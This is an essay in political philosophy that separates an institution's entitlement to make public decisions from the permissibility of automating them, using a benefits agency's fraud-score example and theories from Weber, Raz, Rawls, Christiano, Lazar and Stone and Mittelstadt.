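# Institutional legitimacy and the permissibility of automating public decisions

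## Two questions about an automated public decision

Public bodies decide who receives a pension, what a household owes in tax and whether a foreigner may stay in the country. For decades they have automated parts of this work, more recently with systems whose decision rules are derived from past data. This raises two moral questions. The first is whether the institution has legitimacy, meaning a moral entitlement to make decisions of a given kind for or about the people subject to them. The second is whether automation is permissible, meaning that it is morally acceptable to replace human deliberation on that kind of decision with an automated procedure, given how the procedure works.

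Suppose a statute, passed by an elected parliament, gives a benefits agency the power to decide claims for income support and to stop improper payments. At present, a caseworker who suspects an improper payment opens the file, writes to the claimant and reads the reply before deciding. The agency proposes a quicker process, in which a machine learning system gives every claim a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that the payment is improper. If the score reaches 0.9, the payment will stop without an official looking at the claim first.

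A claimant who loses her income in this way could object that the agency has no right to decide whether she gets the money. That objection is weak on the facts given, though theories of legitimacy differ over how far a statute can establish an agency's right to decide. She could also accept that the agency may stop her payment, but object to its doing so based on a number, before anyone has considered her case. Showing that the statute was properly enacted would not answer this second objection, and a careful procedure would not answer the first if it were sound. For example, if a private debt collector began vetting benefit claims on his own initiative, she could object that he had no right to judge hers, however carefully he read each file.

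### Authority, office and deliberation

Public authority is the power of a state body to make decisions that bind people or settle their rights, benefits and burdens. The agency holds this power by delegation, which means handing over a task or a power to decide while keeping responsibility for it. Parliament cannot examine every claim, so it delegates to the agency, and the head of the agency delegates to caseworkers. Parliament can still amend the statute, and the head still answers for what the caseworkers do. The proposal would add another delegation, from the caseworkers to software.

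An agency of this kind is a bureaucracy. The classic account is in *Economy and Society*, by the German sociologist Max Weber, published after his death in 1920. Weber describes a hierarchy in which general rules fix what each office may do, and higher offices can correct lower ones. The powers belong to the office, so the official who fills it is salaried and trained but has no personal claim to those powers and gives them up on leaving. Officials pass cases to one another in written files. Ideally, a claimant's treatment depends on the rules and the file, regardless of which official handles the case.

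Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against an action before deciding, and in a bureaucracy it happens at two points. Legislators and senior officials deliberate when they make a rule, such as one defining what counts as an improper payment and how much evidence is needed to stop it. Front-line officials, the public employees who apply policy to individual people, deliberate again when they apply the rule, because rules seldom settle everything. If the statute excuses a claimant who had "good reason" for reporting a change late, somebody has to judge whether three weeks in hospital is a good reason. Discretion is this room to choose among lawful answers based on the particular case. A proposal to "replace deliberation" may threaten deliberation at either point, or both.

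Machine learning is a family of methods for deriving a decision rule from data instead of having people write it. The agency would begin with training data, say 50,000 old claims. Each claim has some facts (how long the claim has run, how often the claimant has moved, how declared earnings compare with tax records) and a label recording whether investigators found the payment improper. A learning algorithm searches for the way of combining the facts that best reproduces the labels. The resulting model takes the facts of a new claim and returns a score. If investigators found 900 improper payments among 1,000 old claims with a certain combination of facts, a new claim with the same combination will score about 0.9.

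This inductive reasoning draws a general rule from particular examples and applies it to the next case because that case resembles them. The score of 0.9 describes the thousand earlier claims, and the new claimant may be like the hundred whose payments were in order. Someone at the agency chose the threshold of 0.9 rather than deriving it from the data, and that choice determined how many mistaken stoppages the agency would accept.

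### Three forms of automation

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Introducing one can change an agency's work in quite different ways. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) sort these changes by where the decision rule comes from.

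In the simplest form of automation, programmers translate an existing rule into code. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes an example from Catalonia, where a 2015 regional law obliges energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to customers who cannot pay and who meet criteria such as low income. Municipal staff used to check eligibility by hand across several databases, and by one estimate more than half of the eligible households missed out. Software now collects the data, applies predefined rules and fills in the eligibility report, and the same inputs always give the same result. Municipalities that had applied an unclear law in different ways now use the same criteria. People still make the rules, but they exercise little or no judgement in individual cases. Barocas and colleagues, following the legal scholar Danielle Citron, point out that where a policy is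 vague, the programmer has to make it precise and so ends up defining policy without any authority to do so.

A second form starts from officials' informal judgement, which nobody has written down. Machine learning finds a rule that reproduces their past decisions, and software then applies it in their place. The chapter uses the example of essay marking, where a model learns to give the grades that teachers gave to similar essays. A benefits agency could similarly train a model on its caseworkers' past decisions to stop or continue payments. This could even out differences between strict and lenient caseworkers. But a model can reach the same decisions as people on different grounds. An essay model can match teachers' grades fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good writers tend to use, even if it cannot detect whether the essay makes sense.

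In the remaining form, which Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimization, decision-makers choose an outcome to predict, the target, and the algorithm finds which facts predict it and how much weight each should carry. It is not modelled on a written policy or past judgements. Their example is university admissions. A traditional committee argues about achievement, character and special circumstances, and about how much each should count. Under predictive optimization, the committee would choose a target, such as the grades an applicant would earn if admitted, and the algorithm would derive the weights from the data. The algorithm therefore takes over a large part of the deliberation that goes into making the rule, even though officials could apply the finished rule by hand.

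Barocas and colleagues see some benefit in that. They cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance, where housing authorities rank veterans above households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. The rule-makers may have intended this, but they rarely made their reasons explicit in their deliberations. With a target, policy-makers at least have to state what they want to achieve. But every other consideration, such as need or desert, then has to be built into the target or left out.

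The benefits agency's score looks like predictive optimization, and the agency would no doubt defend it as a system that finds what really predicts improper payments. But the chapter warns that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target actually imitate human judgement. If "improper" in the training data means that a caseworker once judged the payment improper, the model is predicting caseworkers' judgements. The agency can then claim only that the system does roughly what its staff used to do, which is a more modest defence and inherits whatever was wrong with the staff's decisions.

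Governments use all of these techniques, in uneven amounts. In a sample of 200 government uses, the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and only limited use of generative AI, which produces new text or images. The last finding is quickly becoming outdated. The US Congress's audit office, GAO (2025), counted 282 generative uses at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses of all kinds, more than double the previous year's figure, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of them had reached deployment or a pilot. Common purposes include summarizing text, finding patterns in data,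 prediction and chatbots, and 102 entries involve Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. Social security bodies mostly use AI to answer clients' questions, process documents and detect fraud.

Such inventories count tools, so they do not measure how often software has replaced an official's judgement. When a language model summarises a claimant's file, the caseworker still makes the decision, but the model determines much of what the caseworker reads.

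A test by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions resembles the running example but does not go as far. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department is testing a model that selects claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review, and says that staff will make all the decisions. In an October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister denied that the department uses AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, which is a different step from selecting them for review. The difference between selecting a claim and stopping a payment matters a good deal. The department's existing reviews already focus on claims at risk of being wrong, and reviewers found errors in 20 per cent of the claims they checked in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit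 overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If selection alone had stopped payments, four in five of the people affected would have lost money on claims in which reviewers found no error. An agency that stopped payments automatically would presumably set a stricter threshold, but it would still make the same kind of error, with no reviewer to catch it.

### Why the comparison is with bureaucracy

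Barocas and colleagues argue that automated decisions should be compared with those of an organization, not a single person. They therefore reject a common argument for automation, namely that a model may be hard to understand but so is a caseworker's mind, and that models are often demonstrably less biased than people. One person rarely decides alone, at their own discretion, who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Organizations make these decisions under formal rules, with several people in prescribed roles, partly because individual judgement is subjective and inconsistent. Many have also added procedural protections so that decisions are open to view and rest on relevant information, and so that the people affected can challenge and correct them.

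When an automated system is compared with an organization, the inscrutability of human minds counts against automation. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that conventional systems of decision require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". An agency asks a caseworker for a letter stating the ground of the decision, which a supervisor or a tribunal can check against the file, and not for an accurate account of her thought processes. The agency requires the letter because her thinking is hidden, so the inscrutability of human minds can hardly excuse an automated system that sends no such letter.

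In the running example, this changes what the agency has to show. The agency may have evidence that the score identifies improper payments more often than the average caseworker does, but that evidence compares the score with only one part of the procedure it would replace. The procedure also includes the claimant's chance to reply and the supervisor's power to reverse a bad decision, which a test of accuracy on old files does not measure.

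The argument applies only to the extent that the protections exist in practice. Barocas and colleagues concede that bureaucracies rarely discipline their staff fully, and that they can be as capricious and inscrutable as individuals while being far more dehumanizing. If the agency's caseworkers in fact spend two minutes on a file and send everyone the same form letter, little of value would be lost by replacing them with the score. Arguably this shows only that the old procedure was defective too. The agency then has a reason to fix its procedure, perhaps with the help of software, but no particular reason to accept a replacement with the same defects. The comparison does not rule out automation in general either. Barocas and colleagues think that agencies and firms could often build protections around an automated system, but are reluctant to because the protections reduce the savings.

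### Four combinations and one overworked word

The two questions are distinct, so their answers can combine in four ways. The examples in the table are invented and differ only in the institution and the procedure. The verdicts on the institution and the procedure are assumed in each case.

| | Permissible procedure | Impermissible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution entitled to decide** | A pensions agency under an elected parliament lets software raise every pension by the rate in the statute, and staff correct mistakes on request. | The same agency lets a score that nobody can explain stop people's pensions, and it hears no appeals. |
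| **Institution not entitled to decide** | A junta that has overthrown the parliament raises pensions with the same software and the same corrections. | The junta stops pensions by the same unexplained score, and it hears no appeals. |

Readers tend to resist the lower left cell because the pensioners there receive the right money. But these pensioners object to the junta running the pension system, and correct payments do not answer that objection. The benefits agency in the running example belongs in the upper row if its statute gives it the authority it appears to give, though which column it belongs in is debatable.

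Much of the literature uses the word "legitimacy" for both dimensions of this grid, which obscures the difference between them. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask whether automated decision-making is legitimate, they mean whether using it at all in a given setting is morally justifiable, which is a question of permissibility. Political philosophers generally use the word for the entitlement to hold power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, adopt this second usage and borrow a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who separates who may exercise a power from how they exercise it and for what ends. On their view, legitimacy concerns the "who", such as why Magistrate Smith may set the conditions of a defendant's bail when Joe may not, while accuracy and fairness concern the "how". They accuse Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, among others, of conflating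 the two.

The charge is partly a dispute about vocabulary, since the chapter states what it means by "legitimacy". But the chapter also holds that the justifiability of a system affects the legitimacy of the organization deploying it, and it explains the organization's legitimacy by the need for people to believe that the organization is broadly in line with social values. Within a page, the chapter has applied the word to a procedure, an institution and a public attitude. A reader could easily conclude that an agency with an accurate and contestable system has thereby earned the right to decide, the inference Stone and Mittelstadt want to block.

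Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an institution is entitled to decide. This idea also goes back to Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on such a belief. The belief may be mistaken, as when people trust an agency because they have never heard how it decides. The OECD cites a survey in 27 countries in which 40 per cent of respondents thought it good for users if AI helped to process and approve applications to social programmes. That figure is evidence about whether the public would tolerate the benefits agency's score. But even a figure of 90 per cent would not settle whether the agency has the right to stop a payment, or whether it is acceptable to stop one by score alone.

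## What entitles an institution to decide

Legitimacy is the moral entitlement to decide, and an institution can have it for some decisions and people but not others. A benefits agency might be entitled to decide residents' income support claims, but not custody disputes or claims made in a neighbouring country. This definition leaves open what a legitimate institution may do that others may not, and where its entitlement comes from. Philosophers disagree about both.

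### Belief and entitlement

Public belief in an institution's legitimacy is a poor candidate for the source of its entitlement to decide, since that belief can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the standards an institution has to meet come before any belief that it meets them. Weber was interested in the belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that he thought people may accept an order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders or because they trust its legality. A claimant who trusts an agency because it always paid her mother adds as much to its perceived legitimacy as one who trusts it because she has read the statute.

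Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that people are good at spotting illegitimate institutions, so opinion polls may not be even a rough guide to legitimacy. People stop questioning an institution they deal with every week, and Enron and Volkswagen enjoyed good reputations until their misconduct came out. Software makes illegitimacy especially hard to spot because automated decisions look objective and private suppliers often keep the workings of their systems secret.

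The political theorist David Beetham proposed a test that falls between measuring public approval and applying an independent moral standard. On his view, a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from their believing it legitimate. Suppose most residents hold that nobody should lose their income without a hearing, and trust the agency because they assume it holds hearings. If it doesn't, it fails by their own standards, even if polls show that they approve of it. This test improves on counting approval, but people's standards may themselves be faulty. If a majority thought immigrants deserved no hearing, then by this test the agency could legitimately deny them one.

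Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. The agency depends on claimants to honestly report changes in their lives, and they are less likely to do so if they think it has no right to ask. Stone and Mittelstadt add that campaigners can use public disapproval to force an institution to change, as they did with Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour.

### Permission, power and duty

Suppose the agency finds that it has overpaid a claimant by £400. It orders her to repay the money by March and says it will otherwise deduct the sum from later payments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes several things that an entitlement to do this could mean.

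Suppose an agency orders a claimant to pay £400 by March. The weakest entitlement it could have is a liberty to rule, which means that it does no wrong in issuing and enforcing the order. That liberty alone does not give the claimant a duty to pay. A normative power is stronger, because it lets the agency create that duty by announcing its decision. The duty is content-independent, meaning that it depends on who gave the order and in what form, not on whether the order is a good one. A full right to rule combines the liberty and the power with a claim on her obedience, so that she wrongs somebody if she ignores the order.

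A benefits agency needs no right to be obeyed for much of what it does. When it stops a payment, it changes the claimant's position but gives her no order to obey. Arthur Applbaum argues that legitimate authority in general works like this. It can change people's rights and duties, but that does not necessarily give them a duty to obey. William Edmundson also defends a weaker requirement than obedience, a duty not to interfere when a just state administers its laws in good faith. The agency therefore needs permission to stop payments and the power to change what people are due. Whether claimants also have a general duty to obey it is a separate question, and one that is harder to answer in the agency's favour.

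### Institutions below the state

Most theories of legitimacy take the state as their model, but a benefits agency is only part of a state. Nathan Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy* (2018), starts instead from institutions of every kind, including social clubs, temples and the World Trade Organization. Institutions let people coordinate to obtain goods they could not obtain alone. But people disagree about which goods matter and which institutions serve them well. If everybody obstructed the institutions they thought mistaken, few institutions could work. People therefore need a shared standard for when to leave an institution alone. Because they disagree about justice, that standard has to demand less than justice does. Adams takes this problem from Allen Buchanan, who calls it the metacoordination problem. Adams's solution is that legitimacy is only a right to function without coercive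 interference.

An institution's right to decide derives from its members, who are free to associate and to follow rules they accept. An institution can forfeit this right, much as an attacker forfeits the right not to be restrained, but a single wrong is seldom enough. Adams thinks institutions, like individuals, have a limited "right to do wrong", partly because no institution could tackle a difficult problem if every mistake left it open to attack. How much leeway an institution has depends on its goal. The Ku Klux Klan has none, since it uses violence for ends that nobody needs to pursue. A golf club with racist membership rules deserves condemnation and protest, but Adams thinks outsiders may not forcibly shut it down. An institution that forces people to follow its rules must meet a much stricter standard. At the very least, it must be necessary for a goal that morality requires.

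The benefits agency has a fair chance of meeting that standard. Keeping people out of destitution is plausibly a required goal, and in most modern societies it is hard to see what besides a public body could do it. If so, a claimant whose payment the agency wrongly stops may appeal, sue or campaign, but may not barricade the caseworkers' office, even if she thinks the agency does not deserve her loyalty.

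Adams's account also covers bodies that give no orders. He imagines a purely advisory institution whose advice almost everyone follows. When it advises women not to work outside the home, employers and schools turn away the few women who ignore it. The institution's legitimacy is then in question, although it has forced nobody to do anything. A fraud unit that only recommends stopping payments would be in much the same position if caseworkers always followed its recommendations.

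An institution's right to function does not determine which decisions it may make. A debt collector may have the right to run his firm but no right to vet benefit claims. Adams could reply that the debt collector would violate claimants' rights by vetting their claims, but that reply would need to explain why the benefits agency does not violate the same rights when it stops the same payments. Adams accepts that a body that coerces people as widely as a modern state does probably needs some authority over the use of coercion. His account sets a minimum requirement but does not explain where that authority comes from, so other theories are needed for that.

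### Competence: Raz's service conception

An agency would probably defend its right to decide by pointing to its competence. It has tax records and trained staff, while a claimant who works irregular shifts may struggle to calculate what she is owed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his general theory of authority, the service conception, on considerations like these. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. His answer consists mainly of three theses.

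Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects and bear on what they should do in the circumstances. For example, people have reason to contribute a fair share to common purposes, and a tax authority works out what that share is. Under the pre-emption thesis, the directive excludes and replaces some of those reasons. The tax bill replaces the taxpayer's own estimate of her fair share, so she does not weigh one against the other.

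According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably comply better with the reasons B already has by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz later added an independence condition, which exempts matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as choosing one's friends.

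Some of the agency's rules do well on this test. A claimant has reason not to take more than she is due, and she will probably manage this better by reporting every change in earnings within seven days, as the rules require, than by guessing which changes matter. The test is harder to apply to a stopped payment, which gives her no directive to follow. Stopping the payment could serve her by sparing her from keeping money she ought to return, but only if she does owe the money, and she may know better than the agency whether she does.

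The authority the thesis supports also varies from person to person. A welfare rights lawyer who knows the rules better than the caseworkers would be less subject to the agency than her clients are. Raz accepts such results and so doubts that states have all the authority they claim. An agency that has to apply the same rules to everyone can hardly work that way.

Other critics argue that competence is the wrong kind of ground for authority. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The adviser still has no standing to demand obedience, and the client does not answer to him for ignoring the advice. Raz replied that the power to impose a duty is distinct from the right to demand that people perform it. He could also treat personal finance as a matter that people may decide for themselves. Thomas Christiano gives a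 more troubling example, in which George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows anyone else would run it better. He can best slow production by following their orders, so the normal justification thesis appears to give the Nazis authority over him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Adams has suggested repairing the theory by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for its power. That would exclude the Nazis, but authority would then no longer rest only on the benefit to the person who obeys.

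Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003), argues that Raz's thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate, because it compares how well people do with and without somebody else's directives, and a democracy has no sharp division between those who give directives and those who are bound by them. Raz's theory also requires that subjects be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani (2021) doubts that this condition can be met. It would be especially hard to meet for an agency whose claimants cannot find out how it decides.

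In his slides *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Hugo Cyr applies Raz's theses on authority to automated government decisions. He argues that fair procedure may require an intelligible explanation, even though, on the pre-emption thesis, the point of accepting an authority is that one need not check its reasons. Dependence requires a directive to reflect the reasons that apply to the person. It fails when programmers code the wrong rule, or when a model learns from skewed records, such as those that cover families on public assistance but miss families with private insurance. These faults lie in how a system decides, so they concern the permissibility of automation at least as much as the institution's entitlement. Cyr also thinks that for some decisions, being right matters less than being "ours". He calls authorities over such decisions existential,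 as opposed to functional, a distinction that gives Cyr (2015), *Functional and Existential Authorities*, its title.

### Consent

On Raz's theory, a person can come under an authority without agreeing to it. Consent theorists disagree. John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can be subject to another's commands without agreeing to it. Consent works like a promise. People who give it take on a duty to obey and hand over some of their power over their own lives. This would explain both why the state may enforce its rules and why its subjects should follow them.

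But hardly anyone has consented to be governed. Locke relied on tacit consent, which people supposedly give by living in a country. Silence can sometimes count as consent, as when a board's chair proposes a meeting date and nobody objects. John Simmons argues that it counts only if everyone understands what silence means, objecting is easy, and objecting does not have severe consequences. David Hume compared the ordinary subject to a man carried aboard a ship who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board does not show that he agrees to obey.

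The benefits agency might have a stronger claim to consent than the state, since it can ask for it. Suppose a claimant signs an application form declaring that she accepts the agency's decisions. Her position is still close to that of Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea, because she would lose her income if she refused. But her signature may still bind her. Harry Beran pointed out that people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as soldiers do when they surrender on terms, and nobody thinks such agreements are void for that reason.

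A better objection comes from Lea Brilmayer's version of the boardroom, in which a window washer proposes the date. The board's silence commits it to nothing, because he had no standing to make the proposal. Likewise, if the debt collector sent out the agency's form, people's signatures would not give him control of public money. The form can work only if the agency already has the right to run the scheme and set its conditions, so that right cannot come from the signature. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends Locke against Brilmayer on the grounds that anyone may propose an authority where none exists yet. That may save his account of how states are founded, but it does not help an agency that joins an existing legal order.

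Stone and Mittelstadt apply consent to automated systems and find two obstacles. Consent has to be informed, yet people often do not know that a system is deciding about them. Even if they do, the methods for explaining machine learning models may not help those without expertise. To be informed, people would arguably also need to know about the training data and how the organization uses the output. Consent also has to be voluntary, but often there is only one provider, as when a court subjects a defendant to a risk assessment. In other cases every provider uses such a system, or the one that does not is out of reach, such as a school too far away. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so if consent were the test, illegitimate systems would affect them most.

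Better disclosure would remove some of these problems, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that part of the public will never understand the systems well enough to give meaningful consent. They would rely on consent only for low-stakes uses where people can reasonably do without the service, and income support is clearly not one of these.

Consent theory can also make the conditions for authority too strict. If consent is strictly necessary, someone could escape the authority of a perfectly just agency by refusing consent out of spite, or to avoid paying for a scheme that protects them too.

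### Reasons that everyone could share

John Rawls tried to respect people's opinions without giving each person a veto. Under his principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate if it is exercised in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all reasonable and rational citizens can endorse. Reasonable citizens propose only terms they would accept themselves, and they recognise that intelligent people will go on disagreeing about hard moral questions. The case for the essentials must therefore rest on public reasons, such as equal political rights, common sense and uncontroversial science. It cannot rest on the teachings of one religion, because others can reasonably reject them.

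The test applies to the agency indirectly. The agency passes if the parliament that created it sits under an acceptable constitution, even if some citizens reject some of the rules about benefits. A claimant who thinks the rates are unjustly low cannot on that ground alone deny that the agency is entitled to decide, because Rawls allows that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

Christiano objects that the agreement Rawls needs does not exist. If the standard for counting as "reasonable" is demanding, the theory ignores many people who actually disagree, and if it is undemanding, the people who meet it will not agree on basic principles. Rawls answers that citizens should set aside any principle that others do not share and rely on the rest. But suppose some citizens believe that income should follow desert and others reject this. Setting desert aside gives the second group the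 institutions they wanted and leaves the first group under institutions they think unjust. Arguments over benefits are very often arguments about desert, so the objection has some force here.

Reuben Binns suggested that public reasons could settle disputes between those who use automated systems and those subject to them. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls designed public reason for fundamental questions about the structure of society, where people agree enough for shared reasons to produce an answer. Designers face much narrower questions. Someone building a tool to predict reoffending has to choose between detaining more people who would not have reoffended and releasing more who will. The right balance depends on how prison affects people's work, health and families, and on how much risk a community should bear. Reasonable people disagree about all of this, so shared reasons do not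 settle the designer's choice.

The benefits agency's threshold of 0.9 raises the same difficulty. Lowering it to 0.8 would catch more improper payments but wrongly leave more people without money. A commitment to equal citizenship does not determine which number to choose.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. The first is for systems that belong to society's basic structure, where public reasons do give answers. Iason Gabriel has argued that some systems now belong to it because they influence major institutions so much. The second is for groups whose members already share many beliefs, such as a profession, where public reason may also work. There is a good case that a national income support scheme falls under the first exception. Public reasons could then settle whether people on the edge of poverty should have some protection against arbitrary loss of income, but they would still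 not set a threshold.

### Democratic authorisation

When reasons don't settle a question, people can vote, and Christiano's theory explains why the result should bind those who lose. People who live together need common laws on matters such as property and education, but they disagree about what justice requires. They are also fallible, and each tends to see other people's interests through their own. The law must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can all see, not just according to somebody's theory. Christiano calls this public equality. Some citizens will think any given policy on benefits unfair, so no such policy can show everyone that they are treated as equals, but a procedure that gives everyone an equal vote and a fair chance to argue can. A person who then disobeys the result because she is sure that her own theory of justice is better places her judgement above everyone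 else's and so treats them as inferiors.

This gives citizens a duty to obey that does not depend on the merits of each law. The duty has limits, since an assembly that voted to strip a minority of basic rights would destroy the equality that gives it authority. Critics such as Richard Arneson and Steven Wall ask why visible equality should take priority over justice itself. Christiano answers that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them justly. That seems a good reply to somebody who has narrowly lost a vote on benefit rates, but a weaker one to somebody whom the winning policy leaves with nothing to live on.

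David Estlund uses an idea he calls normative consent to help explain why democratic decisions bind those who disagree with them. He argues that when it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the refusal has no effect. Suppose that after a flood only one official can coordinate the rescue boats. A boat owner who refuses to recognise her authority is still bound by her directions, because he had no right to refuse. Simmons's general objection to hypothetical consent presumably applies here too. In his view, an argument that people ought to agree to an arrangement shows that it is a good one, but only their actual agreement can give a particular institution rights over them.

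Voters do not elect the benefits agency, however, and its staff do not decide claims by majority vote. On Christiano's view, the democratic assembly has authority in its own right, while executive agencies and courts have only instrumental authority. They mainly carry out what the assembly has decided and, in some cases, limit the assembly in the name of equality. The agency's authority therefore derives from parliament's. Competence matters again, as it did for Raz, but the standard is now how well the agency serves parliament's aims. If parliament wanted every eligible person to receive support, an agency that stops doubtful claims to meet a savings target is not serving that aim, however efficiently it meets the target.

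Derived authority is simplest where the statute is clear. Where the statute leaves room for discretion, as with "good reason" for a late report, the caseworker has to settle part of what the law requires. That makes it harder to treat the agency as a mere instrument, and the case for visible equality seems to extend to its decisions too. Some writers conclude that officials must make their reasons open to those affected. Cristina Lafont rejects the purely instrumental view of courts.

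Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation is the most promising basis for legitimating automated systems. They argue that any shared life restricts freedom to some extent, so the real objection to power is that it places some people above others. Democracy answers this objection by giving everyone equal influence over how they are governed, even when they cannot agree. In the 2024 version of their paper, they called the prevailing theories of legitimacy ill-suited to automated systems. In the milder 2025 journal version, they say that consent and public reason can legitimate some systems and that democratic authorisation applies more broadly, but they do not expect one method to fit every case.

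Millions of people cannot vote on the design of every system, so they need representatives. But a member of parliament has far more say over a law than a voter does, so requiring equal influence might rule out representation. Stone and Mittelstadt answer this objection with Niko Kolodny's idea that institutions can make representatives beholden to the people. This requires free elections in which candidates commit themselves to clear policies, voters who have enough information to judge those policies, and ways to contest decisions afterwards. They think existing legislatures and regulators come close enough to meeting these conditions that countries can use them instead of inventing new bodies.

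Another worry is that voters and politicians know too little to decide technical questions. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that, in principle, this worry is misplaced, because expertise does not entitle anyone to rule, and some inefficiency may have to be accepted for power to be legitimate. But they also want a solution that organizations will adopt, and they take insurance as their model. Parliament and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and what counts as discrimination, and insurers set premiums within those limits. Public bodies could likewise set general rules for automated systems and let experts work out how to comply.

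This is sensible for many choices, such as which learning algorithm to use. The threshold of 0.9 is harder to place because it looks like a technical setting but determines how many mistaken stoppages to accept, which is the kind of question parliament is supposed to decide. A statute that told the agency only to "stop improper payments" would leave that choice to whoever configured the software. For the insurance model to work, legislators have to know which settings are policy choices, and they will need experts to tell them.

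The last objection is that equal influence does not exist anywhere, because wealth and education give some citizens much more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that legitimacy is a matter of degree. The closer a procedure comes to equal influence, the more legitimacy it confers, and some procedures fall so far short that they confer none. Adams, by contrast, treats legitimacy as something an institution either has or lacks. The difference matters for a benefits agency because its claimants are likely to be among the citizens with the least influence over the law it applies. If legitimacy comes in degrees, the agency may be less entitled to make decisions about them than about the taxpayers who fund it.

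## Whether answering one question settles the other

A benefits agency with a sound statute may defend its software by citing the statute, and a firm may argue that it should be allowed to decide because its software is accurate. Both assume that answering one of the two questions also answers the other.

### Who, how and for what ends

The scheme that Stone and Mittelstadt borrow helps to test that assumption. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) starts by defining power as one-way control. A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes and B cannot do the same to A. Lazar considers such power suspect even when A means well. B is less free because she risks wrongful interference, and she is not A's equal. If A has power over a whole community, the community is not governing itself.

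Good enough results could outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks the objections would leave a moral residue, meaning that something would still be wrong with the arrangement even if it was right to go ahead. He therefore asks what ends a power serves, how its holders exercise it, and who has the right to hold it. The how and who questions are easy in some private cases. If B loves A and A does not love B, A has power over B, but she has a right to it because whom she loves is her own business. These questions are hardest for a state, which governs people and has a great deal of control over their lives.

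Lazar's how-question has the most parts. Those in power must stay within a defined range and use no more power than their purpose needs. They must follow clear rules that people know in advance, and treat like cases alike. Anyone who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the evidence and answer it. People must also have some way to challenge decisions and eventually replace those who make them.

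He uses "legitimacy" for meeting the how-standards and "authority" for the right to hold power, so institutional legitimacy, in the sense of an entitlement to decide, is what he calls authority. The permissibility of automation falls mostly under his how-question, but partly under his what-question, because a score that accurately predicts the wrong thing is not a fit replacement for a caseworker.

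### Good procedure without entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt argue from a case in which Ana is an excellent investor, while her friend Ben spends on impulse and likes risky investments. Ana cares about Ben and would manage his money carefully and fairly.

1. Ana would make decisions about Ben's money in a better way than Ben does, and for his good.
2. Ana is not entitled to make those decisions.
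3. If deciding well and for good ends were enough to create an entitlement, Ana would have one.
4. So deciding well and for good ends is not enough.

Almost everything depends on the second premise. Stone and Mittelstadt support it with smaller cases in which being good at chess, or at spotting the fastest supermarket queue, does not entitle anyone to choose other people's moves or queues. These cases are convincing, but they all concern decisions that already belong to somebody. Ben owns his money, whereas a claimant does not own the benefits budget, and nobody thinks she should decide her own claim. Perhaps the example shows only that competence does not entitle someone to make a decision that belongs to another person.

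A different case avoids this difficulty. Suppose the tax office builds a score that finds improper benefit payments more reliably than the benefits agency can, and starts using it to stop payments, although parliament gave that decision to the agency. The tax office hears objections promptly and corrects its mistakes. The claimants never had a right to decide for themselves, but the tax office has still made a decision it had no authority to make. This supports the second premise for public decisions, at least where an authorised body already exists. If there were no such body and people were going hungry, it would be much less obvious that a competent volunteer had to wait for permission.

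Stone and Mittelstadt argue that other scholars conflate the question of who may hold a power with the question of how it should be used. They say that Barocas and colleagues answer the first question with limits on predictive accuracy, Ari Waldman with fairness, and Calo and Citron with the expertise and efficiency of agencies. Stone and Mittelstadt count even expertise as a standard for using a power, not a ground for holding it, because it helps officials decide well and pursue the right goals.

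The charge is fairer to some of these writers than to others. Critics can call an inaccurate system illegitimate without implying that an accurate one is legitimate, and Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and co-authors treat accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. Their remaining complaint is that if critics object only to errors, a firm that removes the errors will seem to have earned its power. That is a reasonable worry about public debate, but it does not show that the critics reasoned badly. Expertise is also a harder case than Stone and Mittelstadt allow, since legislatures often choose which body to give a power to based on expertise.

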